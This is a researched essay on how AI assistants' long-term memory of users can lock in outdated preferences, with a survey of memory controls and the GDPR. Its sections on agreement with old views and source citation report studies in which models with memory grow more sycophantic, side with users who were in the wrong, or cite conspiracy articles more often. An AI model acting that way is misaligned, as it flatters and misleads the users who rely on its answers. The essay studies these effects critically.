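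*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes a similar claim under the name "relational schema lock-in". It argues that an assistant combines remembered facts into expectations about the user, and that these can come to take precedence over what she asks for now.

Suppose a user told her assistant at 23 that she was shy and hated parties. At 26 she would like to go out more. The old record could hold her back by four routes:

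- **Fewer new options.** The assistant suggests films and quiet cafés, so she seldom hears about anything else.
- **A self-description repeated back.** It starts its advice with "Since you're an introvert", and she goes on thinking of herself as one.
- **The effort of correcting the record.** She has to find the entry and change it, or argue with the assistant each time.
- **Agreement with views she once expressed.** When she wonders whether to go to a colleague's party, it agrees that parties aren't for her.

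None of these requires an incentive to keep her shy, unlike the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues described.

### The case for forgetting

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's *Delete* (2009) makes the best-known argument that people need others to forget. He argues that for most of history, remembering took effort and forgetting was the default, until cheap storage and easy search reversed this. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist. In 2006, a US border guard turned Feldmar away after searching the web and finding an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s.

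Feldmar's problem was that a stranger had power over him, but Mayer-Schönberger also worries about how perfect records affect people's judgment. In another example, a woman looking forward to seeing an old friend comes across emails that remind her how badly he once treated her. The episode had faded from her memory, perhaps deservedly given how he behaved later, and the emails make it vivid again. Mayer-Schönberger thinks forgetting helps people decide in the present and accept that others can change.

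Hannah Arendt made a related argument about forgiveness in *The Human Condition* (1958). Nobody can undo what they have done or foresee all its results. Without forgiveness, she wrote, the consequences of a single deed would confine us for ever. She paired forgiving with promising, which lets people rely on each other in an uncertain future. An assistant needs something like both, since the user may want it to hold her to a resolution and also to stop treating her as the person she used to be.

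Forgiving someone doesn't require forgetting what they did. In *The Ethics of Memory* (2002), Avishai Margalit distinguishes blotting out a wrong, which means forgetting it, from covering it up, which means remembering it but deciding not to let it guide how one treats the offender. Margalit thinks covering up is the better model of forgiveness, because forgiving is something people do, while forgetting just happens to them.

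The law on rehabilitation works similarly. Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, many convictions become "spent" after a set period without reoffending, and most employers may no longer hold them against an applicant. The police keep the record, and some jobs, such as work with children, are exempt.

These arguments only partly apply to an assistant. Disliking parties isn't a wrong, so the user needs no forgiveness for it, and an assistant that remembers it isn't blaming her. But she still has an interest in being able to act without constantly being treated as the person she was. Under Margalit's distinction, that interest gives the assistant a reason to stop using an old record, but not necessarily to delete it.

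There is some evidence that people change more easily when their surroundings stop reminding them of old behaviour. Wood, Tam and Witt (2005) followed students who transferred to a new university and found that their habits of exercising, reading the newspaper and watching television tended to survive the move only if the setting stayed similar. An assistant with persistent memory moves with the person, so it may keep reminding her of old behaviour. But exercise was one of the habits that broke down, so losing such reminders can also disrupt habits that people want to keep.

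### The case for remembering

People have long kept diaries to help them change. Harkin and colleagues (2016) combined 138 experiments in which researchers got some participants to monitor their progress towards a goal, such as losing weight. Monitoring made them moderately more likely to reach it (an effect of 0.40 standard deviations), and it worked better when they physically recorded the results. This is stronger evidence about people than any available for the claim that records hinder change, although the participants were recording progress towards a current goal, not being reminded of old tastes.

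A record can also show people whether they have changed, which they judge badly on their own. Conway and Ross (1984) studied students who had taken a study skills course that did little for them. Afterwards, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and so believed they had improved. An assistant that had kept the original ratings could have shown them that they had rated themselves higher than they remembered. It could also tell the shy user that she went out twice in January and nine times in June, which she might not have noticed.

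Even people who change a great deal don't always want to forget their past. For *Making Good* (2001), the criminologist Shadd Maruna interviewed people in Liverpool who had given up crime and others who were still committing it. Those who had stopped tended to tell a story in which their past prepared them for something better, often helping others avoid the same mistakes. They needed their past for that story, but they also needed to tell it themselves.

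A good friend remembers why you left a job you now feel nostalgic about, and can remind you without assuming that you still think the same. An assistant's memory is less reassuring, because friends forget and see for themselves that you've changed. An assistant can keep an old remark word for word and use it in dozens of answers without anyone asking about the past, whereas a diary stays closed until its owner opens it.

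The argument for remembering supports keeping a record the user can consult, and the argument for forgetting is mostly against acting on that record by default, so the two are compatible. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes something similar. Users could view and delete memories grouped by life project, such as "career change", and the system would periodically ask whether its history still reflects the goals they want it to prioritise.

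### Whether people see fewer new options

A user whose assistant suggests fewer unfamiliar things has fewer chances to discover that she likes one. Suppose she takes up 5% of the unfamiliar suggestions she gets. If 20 of her assistant's next 100 suggestions are unfamiliar, there is a 64% chance that she takes up at least one. If memory cuts the 20 to 5, the chance falls to 23%. If friends and advertisements give her another 20 unfamiliar ideas, and she takes those up at the same rate, the chance is 87% without the cut and 72% with it. Narrowing therefore matters more when more of what she encounters comes through the assistant.

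Kanwal and Tran review psychological research suggesting that people often come to value something more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preference was weak. A user who picks quiet cafés because the assistant lists nothing else might therefore end up preferring them.

The best evidence on whether personalization narrows people's choices comes from recommender systems, and it is mixed. Holtz and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment on Spotify in which some users saw podcasts chosen from their music history and others saw podcasts popular with people of their age and sex. Personal recommendations increased podcast streams by about 29% but reduced the variety of what each person listened to by about 12%. Users' choices also differed more from one another. The experiment compared personal recommendations with popular podcasts, so it doesn't show how they compare with having no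 recommendations.

Lee and Hosanagar (2019) compared shoppers who saw recommendations on a large retailer's website with shoppers who saw none. The recommendations concentrated total sales on fewer products, but individual customers sometimes bought a wider range.

Narrower exposure doesn't necessarily stop people from changing their minds. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the amount of content from like-minded sources that 23,000 Facebook users saw by about a third for three months around the 2020 US election. This had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of their political attitudes. Political views may be harder to change than musical taste, and the reduction was only partial, but if narrow exposure strongly kept people from changing their minds, reducing it would probably have had some measurable effect.

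People can also bypass a recommender. Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that Spotify users whose listening became more varied over time had moved away from algorithmic recommendations and towards music they chose themselves. The study was observational, so it can't show whether the recommendations had limited the variety of their listening.

An assistant could narrow people's options more than a recommender does, because it often gives one answer instead of a page of choices. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how one remembered sentence about the user affects which sources six current models cite. The models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using the same ten search results, and each run included either no memory or one such sentence.

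When the assistant had a memory that the user likes to read a certain publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. When the preferred publisher was right-leaning, GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 24% to 78%. The OpenAI models cited only about three sources per answer, so including a preferred publisher left little room for others. The Claude models cited six or seven, and mostly moved the preferred publisher higher in the order. A memory that the user keeps a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the effect depended on the memory's content.

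An assistant that remembers which newspaper a user likes may serve her better by citing it, but a memory that records a state of mind is more troubling. When the memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24% with no memory. No other model showed a clear increase, and the OpenAI models never cited such an article. A user who had started to doubt her theory would still get the sources that suited it.

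Hagar's experiment is evidence only about models, because no people read the answers. It also used fixed search results, so it may understate the effect, since a real assistant can also use its memory to write the search query.

### Whether a repeated description sticks

Some users complain that assistants rely on outdated impressions of them. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports how users of AI companions, chatbots designed for ongoing relationships, feel about memory. One said of her companion, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." Another described being treated as introverted in every situation despite sometimes being outgoing. A third had moved a role-play forward about two years, in which time her character's grades had improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student.

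These users noticed the mistake and objected to it, so they hadn't simply accepted the description. For the claim to hold, a description must be able to change how people see themselves, and there is some evidence of this from outside AI. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) showed people adverts and told some of them that the advertiser had chosen the advert based on their online behaviour. Those people came to see themselves as more like the advert's intended audience. For example, they saw themselves as more environmentally conscious after an advert for an environmentally friendly product. The effect depended on the implied description being plausible given their past behaviour.

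That condition is a reason for concern because an outdated description is usually plausible. The user really was shy at 23. A random mistake, such as calling her a keen sailor, would not influence her in the same way.

Descriptions can also help people change. In a classroom experiment by Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), children whose teachers kept telling them they were tidy became tidier than children whose teachers told them they should be. An assistant that remembered the user's nine outings in June could tell her that she is someone who goes out. The effect of repeating a description depends on which one the system has kept. Both experiments were short and neither involved an assistant, so they show that the mechanism is possible but give little evidence of how strong it would be over a year.

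### The effort of correcting the record

A user can only correct a record she knows about. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compares how companion and assistant systems work, notes that users often don't fully understand what memory retains. GAIA, one of the systems it covers, counts only the user's own statements as evidence, so that its guesses don't come to be treated as facts about her. Dash and colleagues found that even in ChatGPT, the system itself initiated most saved memories, so a user may not think to look for them.

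Even a user who knows that an entry is outdated may leave it alone. Suppose she spends five seconds a day adding "somewhere lively" to her requests to work around it, and finding and fixing it would take two minutes. Fixing it would save her time after 24 days, but on any given day the workaround is quicker, so she can easily put off the correction for a year. People tend to stay with whatever is already in place. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of default options and found that people chose an option considerably more often when it was the default.

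This shows why a wrong record can last, but a user who adds "somewhere lively" every evening has changed despite her assistant. The burden of correcting the record seems more likely to matter early on, when she isn't sure yet. She has to tell the assistant that she is no longer shy, when she may only want to find out whether she could be more outgoing. Someone who moves to a new town can try being outgoing for a month without announcing it. If the user has to declare a change before the assistant will go along with it, she may not try. This argument is plausible, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

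A user can avoid the problem if her assistant lets her start a conversation without memory or picks up corrections she makes in passing. One of the companion users said that explicit corrections could help.

### Agreement with old views

Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users or flatter them when they shouldn't. Without memory, a model can only agree with views the user expresses in the current conversation. Memory lets it also agree with something the user said months ago and may no longer think.

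*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tests this. In one task, the model answers factual questions after long conversations in which the user mentioned a relevant but misleading belief or preference. For example, the user might say her school taught her that the Great Wall is visible from space, and the model is later asked whether it is.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of these questions correctly without memory. With seven memory systems, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 63%, and the share of answers that followed the user's earlier view rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49% to between 26% and 36%. Xiang and colleagues wrote the memories to point to wrong answers, so the results show that the models are easy to mislead, but not how often this happens in practice.

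A more relevant task in the benchmark tests whether the model follows the user's current preference after an earlier one has been updated, reversed or replaced. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference 16% of the time when it could read the full conversations, and 22 to 49% of the time with the memory systems. Qwen3-8B made this mistake less often with some memory systems than with the full conversations. Because the user has already changed in this task, these errors would annoy her and might make the change harder to live with, but they aren't evidence that she would change back.

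Simple instructions didn't solve the problem. Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate helped when memory conflicted with evidence, at least for some systems, but made the model worse at using relevant memories. Asking it "Are you sure?" lowered its scores overall.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real histories instead of invented ones. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

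The table shows how often this happened without any history, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model also had a student's conversations or a memory profile written from them.

| Model | No history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
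| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile increased agreement much more than the full conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have caused some of the increase. Conversations that had nothing to do with the user also raised agreement, by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout, so a long context can have an effect without any knowledge of the person. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

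The students also hadn't discussed these conflicts with the models before, so the increases reflect a general tendency to side with the user rather than agreement with a view the user had once expressed. Jain and colleagues measured agreement with the students' views separately, by asking them how closely explanations of political topics matched those views. Giving the model the conversations made its explanations match more closely only when it could infer the student's politics from them, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

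These results are all about what models write, but agreement can hinder change only if it affects the person who reads it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues that give partial evidence of such an effect. People who got sycophantic advice about a conflict became less inclined to act considerately towards the other person. So memory can increase agreement in some models, and agreement can make people less willing to reconsider their behaviour. Nobody seems to have tested both steps together, so the effect of memory on people could still be too small to matter.

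### The lock-in hypothesis

A model could also repeat people's old views back to them without persistent memory. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back, and learn them again from the people they have influenced, until a whole population settles on false beliefs.

Their mathematical model has N − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. The people make their own noisy observations and tell the AI what they currently believe. The AI gives each report a weight of λ₁, combines the reports and broadcasts the result, which each person then adds to their own evidence with a weight of λ₂. They treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier reports, and so count those reports twice. Going once around the loop multiplies the weight of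 old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

the recycled evidence grows faster than new observations can correct it, and everyone becomes confident of a wrong answer. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a model would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula suggests that the small ones are harder to create. With one user and one assistant, lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ > 1. If the assistant gives the user's reports full weight, she gets locked in only if she trusts it more than her own observations. Some people may do that on subjects they know little about, but it is a much stronger condition than a weight of 0.1. Their model also concerns matters of fact, whereas there is no external fact about a user's own tastes for her to get wrong.

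The researchers looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. Variety also turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them, all six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

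Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety drops. New versions of the model may attract different tasks, for example. Unlike most of the results on sycophancy, the findings concern real people's messages, but they are about a shared model's influence on a population. They don't show whether an assistant's memory of one user hinders that user from changing.

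### Trials of people with and without memory

No published study appears to have followed people with and without assistant memory over months to see whether they changed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest randomised trial that comes close, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a version that could use their earlier chats, and others got one that couldn't.

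People clearly noticed the memory, rating it at 84 out of 100 on average, against 33 for the version without it. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. With memory, they saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend and AI as slightly more conscious. The trial also measured how much people wanted AI companionship in future, but it didn't test whether memory kept them closer to their old habits, tastes or opinions elsewhere in their lives.

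The trial by Akbulut and colleagues is closer in subject but shorter. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot, including how to set boundaries and repair strained relationships. Depending on their group, the chatbot had a summary of their previous sessions, a profile from a long survey, or no personal information. Neither kind of personalisation changed participants' self-efficacy, meaning their general confidence that they can handle things. Their confidence might have dropped if hearing about their own past had discouraged them. Participants with a personalised chatbot were also less inclined to follow its advice after the first session. Memory can't have caused this in the group with session summaries, because the chatbot had no previous session to draw on yet.

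These mostly null results are weak evidence against the claim, because preference lock-in can occur only when the record is old enough that the person has begun to move away from it. If someone starts using an assistant on Monday, its memory contains no outdated preferences by Friday, and hardly any after four weeks.

A proper test would first have to build up a record of each user. Several thousand people could use an assistant with memory for six months and then say what they would like to change about their lives and what they would like to keep. Researchers would then randomly assign them to three groups for another year. In the first group, the assistant would keep its memory. In the second, its memory would be wiped. In the third, it would keep the old record for users to consult but wouldn't use it unless asked. Including the third group would separate the effects of remembering from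 the effects of acting on what is remembered.

The main outcome should be whether people made the changes they had named, measured outside the assistant. Friends could report how often the shy user goes out, and phones could count steps. Her choices among the assistant's own suggestions would be a poor measure, because the assistant's forecast can influence what she chooses. The researchers should also log how many unfamiliar options each person saw, how often the assistant told them what they were like, how often they tried to correct it, and how often it agreed with an old view. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell which route had caused a difference between the groups.

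Wiping the memory might motivate people just because it feels like a fresh start. To limit this effect, all participants could agree at the start that the memory may be reset, without being told whether or when it happens. Some would still work it out from the assistant's answers.

The trial would need about 1,250 people per group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 25% in the share of people who make their change. If a quarter dropped out, it would need to start with nearly 1,700 per group. It should also report results separately for people who want to change and people trying to keep a resolution, such as staying off cigarettes. Memory could hinder the former and help the latter, and an average over both might show no effect.

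## Correcting, expiring and deleting remembered preferences

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users wipe the assistant's memory and correct single entries. The table shows the main controls that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described on their help pages in 2026.

| The user wants to | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what it remembers | Memory summary, with some details left out | List of topics | Memory summary, for some users |
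| Correct an entry | Highlight it and type a correction | Edit the topic, or tell Claude in a chat | Rewrite the line, or describe the change |
| Keep a subject out | "Don't mention this again" | Leave "sensitive topics" off, which covers only certain subjects | Save an instruction about it |
| Set an expiry | None described | None described | Delete whole chats after 3, 18 or 36 months |
| Pause memory | Turn it off | Pause it | Turn it off |
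| Chat without it | Unpersonalized temporary chat | Incognito chat, or memory off for one chat | Personalization off for one chat |
| Delete everything | Delete the summary and every source | Reset memory | Delete chats and saved instructions, and disconnect apps |

Claude's list is the most complete. Anthropic says it shows everything Claude remembers, although Claude can also search old chats, which are not on the list. ChatGPT's summary may omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources it doesn't display individually. So a user who finds nothing about her diet in the whole summary can't be sure that ChatGPT has no record of it.

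Claude and ChatGPT also handle pauses in memory differently. Suppose a user turns memory off for two weeks after a bereavement because she doesn't want her assistant to draw conclusions from that time. When she turns it back on, Claude won't add those conversations to its memory. ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats still in her history, and OpenAI mentions no exception for chats held while memory was off. To keep those chats out of ChatGPT's memory, she would have to delete them or use temporary chats from the start.

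Gemini comes closest to offering an expiry date. Google deletes chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period or turns off automatic deletion. But the same period applies to everything in a chat, however long each preference is likely to last. Instructions that the user has asked Gemini to save, however, stay until she deletes them, even if the chat that explained them is gone, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

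Users of any of the three assistants can include an end date in the instruction, as in "vegetarian until 28 February", but the model still has to detect that the date has passed.

### Deleting an entry without removing its influence

Deleting a remembered preference does not delete the evidence for it. Suppose the user who became a vegetarian in January deletes "User is vegetarian" from ChatGPT's memory in June. She still has the January chat in which she said she was vegetarian, a meatless shopping list in her files, and an email from a restaurant about its vegetarian menu. If ChatGPT can read any of these, it may conclude again that she is vegetarian.

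OpenAI says that to remove something completely from ChatGPT's memory, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where she first shared it, then remove it from the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The changes can take time to apply, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The option to delete the summary and turn memory off doesn't delete past chats, so ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

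If a user deletes a remembered preference but only some of the chats that suggest it, the system may record it again. Suppose ten old chats suggest that the user is vegetarian, and each has an independent 10% chance of leading the system to restore the deleted entry. The chance that the entry comes back is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If she deletes five of the chats, the chance is still 41%.

Deleting a conversation with Claude does not delete the memory entries made from it, so the user has to delete those separately. In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation removed it from memory too, and users who remember that rule might wrongly assume it still applies. A reset is more thorough in Claude than in ChatGPT. Claude saves memories during conversations instead of going back over old ones, and Anthropic says that Claude's memory starts from scratch after a reset. However, on paid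 plans Claude can still search the old chats unless the user turns that off as well.

To stop Gemini from using something in a past chat, the user has to delete the chat. If the information is also in a connected app, Google says she must disconnect the app too. Deleting the original email or photo may not take effect for days. Turning off Gemini's memory stops it from learning new facts but, as Engadget points out, doesn't delete the old ones.

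Anything the system inferred from a deleted entry can be even harder to find. If it inferred from a gift purchase that a user had a baby, it may also have recorded that she wants early dinners. Deleting the entry about the baby might leave the dinner preference in place, with no record of where it came from.

When a preference has changed, correcting it is usually better than deleting it, because a system that rereads old chats can then find newer evidence, such as "I've been eating meat since April." Deletion is better for entries that were never true, but the system needs some record of the deletion to avoid repeating the mistake. A user who deletes something private might not want even that record kept.

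ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button leaves the source in place and reduces future references to it. But an assistant can stop mentioning a preference and still act on it, and OpenAI's description of the button doesn't rule this out. If ChatGPT stopped writing "since you're vegetarian" but still left out steakhouses, the user would lose the clue that the preference was still there.

Users can test for this by asking the same question with and without memory. Gemini can regenerate a reply without personalization, and ChatGPT has unpersonalized temporary chats. If steakhouses appear only when memory is off, the old diet is probably still affecting the results. Replies also vary by chance, so users would need several attempts each way to be reasonably sure.

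Mozilla measured a similar problem on YouTube in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), with data from 22,722 volunteers. Removing a video from the watch history prevented only 29% of unwanted recommendations, and pressing "Not interested" prevented 11%. YouTube learns from many more clicks than an assistant does, so these figures won't carry over, but they show that a deletion can change little when a system has other evidence.

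### Duties under the GDPR

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives users rights that don't depend on a product's settings. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including preferences that a system has inferred. Four provisions are particularly relevant:

- **Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d).** Personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". A company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose it uses them for.
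- **Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e).** A company may keep data that identify someone only for as long as its purposes require.
- **Rectification, Article 16.** People can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own.
- **Erasure, Article 17.** People can have data erased on several grounds, for example if the company no longer needs them. There are exceptions, such as data needed for legal claims.

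The duties of accuracy and storage limitation apply even if nobody complains. This matters for stale preferences because the user may not know the record exists.

The GDPR's storage limitation principle, which requires that personal data be kept no longer than necessary, is difficult to apply to an assistant meant to remember a user's preferences for years. The assistant no longer needs a preference for cafés near a conference once the conference is over. Whether to delete an old dietary preference is less clear, because a dated record can help the system interpret later changes. The regulation's preamble says companies should set time limits for erasure or periodic review, so keeping every old preference in case it proves useful would be hard to defend.

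A user can also have her data erased if she withdraws the consent a company relied on and the company has no other legal ground for using it. Google says it relies on consent for Gemini's memory under EU and UK law. Yet the memory setting is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*. Under the GDPR, silence or inactivity doesn't count as consent, so Google's two statements are compatible only if it asks users in some other way or has changed the default since the launch.

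Google's privacy notice also cites its "legitimate interests", a legal ground separate from consent, for using past conversations to give more relevant answers. Withdrawing consent to memory may therefore not entitle a user to have the underlying chats erased, though she can delete them herself.

### Whether an outdated preference is inaccurate data

Whether an outdated preference counts as inaccurate depends on what the record claims and how the company uses it. An assistant could store the January diet in any of these forms:

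- "The user is vegetarian."
- "On 12 January, the user said that she was vegetarian."
- "There is a 70% chance that the user is vegetarian."

If the user went back to eating meat in April, the first statement is now false. The second is still true, but it may not be accurate for the assistant's purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers were his personal data and that their accuracy depended on the purpose of collecting them. A wrong answer is accurate data because it correctly shows what the candidate knew at the time. By the same reasoning, the dated remark is accurate as history, but it is out of date for choosing a restaurant in June, because that choice depends on what she eats now.

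The probability is a harder case. European data protection authorities discussed a similar one in their guidelines on profiling, which they revised in 2018. A doctor's computer system puts a patient in a group that is likely to develop heart disease. If the patient never develops it, the profile wasn't necessarily inaccurate, because it only stated a likelihood. The patient can still add a statement, and the authorities say that the right to rectification covers both the profile and the data used to create it.

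An inferred preference can be inaccurate, not just unlikely, because assistants often store an inference as a plain sentence, which the model may treat as a fact. A probability can also be unreasonable given the evidence. In this example, if the user has ordered steak 20 times since April, a system with access to those orders has no good basis for the 70% figure.

An inferred preference probably becomes inaccurate if the user has changed and the company still presents it as a current fact. This wouldn't make the company responsible for catching every change of mind, since the law requires only reasonable steps and some changes leave no evidence.

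Users should be able to have a remembered preference corrected easily. In *Deldits* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Hungary couldn't require a transgender refugee to prove he had undergone gender reassignment surgery before it corrected his gender in the asylum register. Authorities may ask for reasonably necessary evidence, but for a record of a user's taste in food, the user's word should be enough.

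The accuracy duty also applies when an old preference comes back after a correction. If a company removes the old diet on Monday and its system infers it again on Friday from the January chat, the company holds inaccurate data again. It should stop inferring the old diet from that chat, but it wouldn't have to delete the chat, which the user may want to keep.

European users may have a right to a correction but lack the easiest way to make one. Google suggests the memory summary as one option, alongside a formal request, but officially offers the summary only to US adults with a paid plan. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported that the summary also worked on a free account outside the United States, though only in a browser.

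### Whether people use the controls

Studies of older services suggest that many people don't know such controls exist. Facebook used to show users a list of the interests it had inferred for advertising. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 963 American users for *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), 74% said they hadn't known about the list. After looking at their own list, 27% said it didn't describe them accurately.

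Even people who see their data may leave it unchanged. Farke and colleagues showed 153 people Google's record of their activity in *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021). Many were surprised by how much it contained, but only 25% said they would change any settings or behaviour. On average, participants were less concerned about data collection after viewing it.

These services weren't assistants, and people may care more about a memory that affects the answers they get every day. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, for example, the user who had treated saved memories as configuration wrote that the explicit list was a big part of why they had stayed with ChatGPT. Assistants also let people make corrections in conversation, so few visits to a settings page wouldn't prove that users had stopped correcting their records.

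### What user control can and can't fix

For a correction to work, the user has to notice that something is wrong, connect it with a stored preference and change the record, and the change has to last. If the chances of these four steps were 40%, 50%, 80% and 80%, only 13% of stale preferences would be fixed. Making every change last would raise that to 16%, while doubling the chance that users notice the problem would raise it to 26%.

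User control works best when a mistake is obvious, such as restaurant suggestions for a city the user has left, and worst when the assistant silently leaves something out.

ChatGPT's Sources feature can appear below a reply and show which chat, memory, file or email contributed to it. The user may be able to mark a source as not relevant. If an outdated "vegetarian" memory appeared under a list of restaurants, the user would have a chance to correct it before choosing one. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response, so even a careful user can still miss stale entries.

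User corrections can't prevent every failure. By the time a user withdraws the permission to send Tom the sales figures, Tom may already have them. A user also can't correct a record about a friend's allergy if she doesn't know that the allergy has changed. Even after a successful correction, the next answer may be wrong, because an assistant can have the new information and not act on it, as in the STALE tests.

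Easy deletion weakens precommitments. Alice could delete her instruction to refuse fast food as soon as she wanted a burger, unless the product let her set a delay on such changes. A one-day delay that she had chosen herself would probably be lawful, because the GDPR requires companies to act on requests for correction or erasure "without undue delay" and normally allows up to a month to respond.

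The most reliable way to keep some preferences from going stale is not to store them. Claude's default settings keep a religious diet out of memory, for example, so there is no saved entry to become outdated. If a user turns sensitive topics on and later turns them off, Claude deletes the sensitive entries it has saved. A user who leaves sensitive topics off has to mention her diet each time, which is a nuisance but tells Claude what she wants now.
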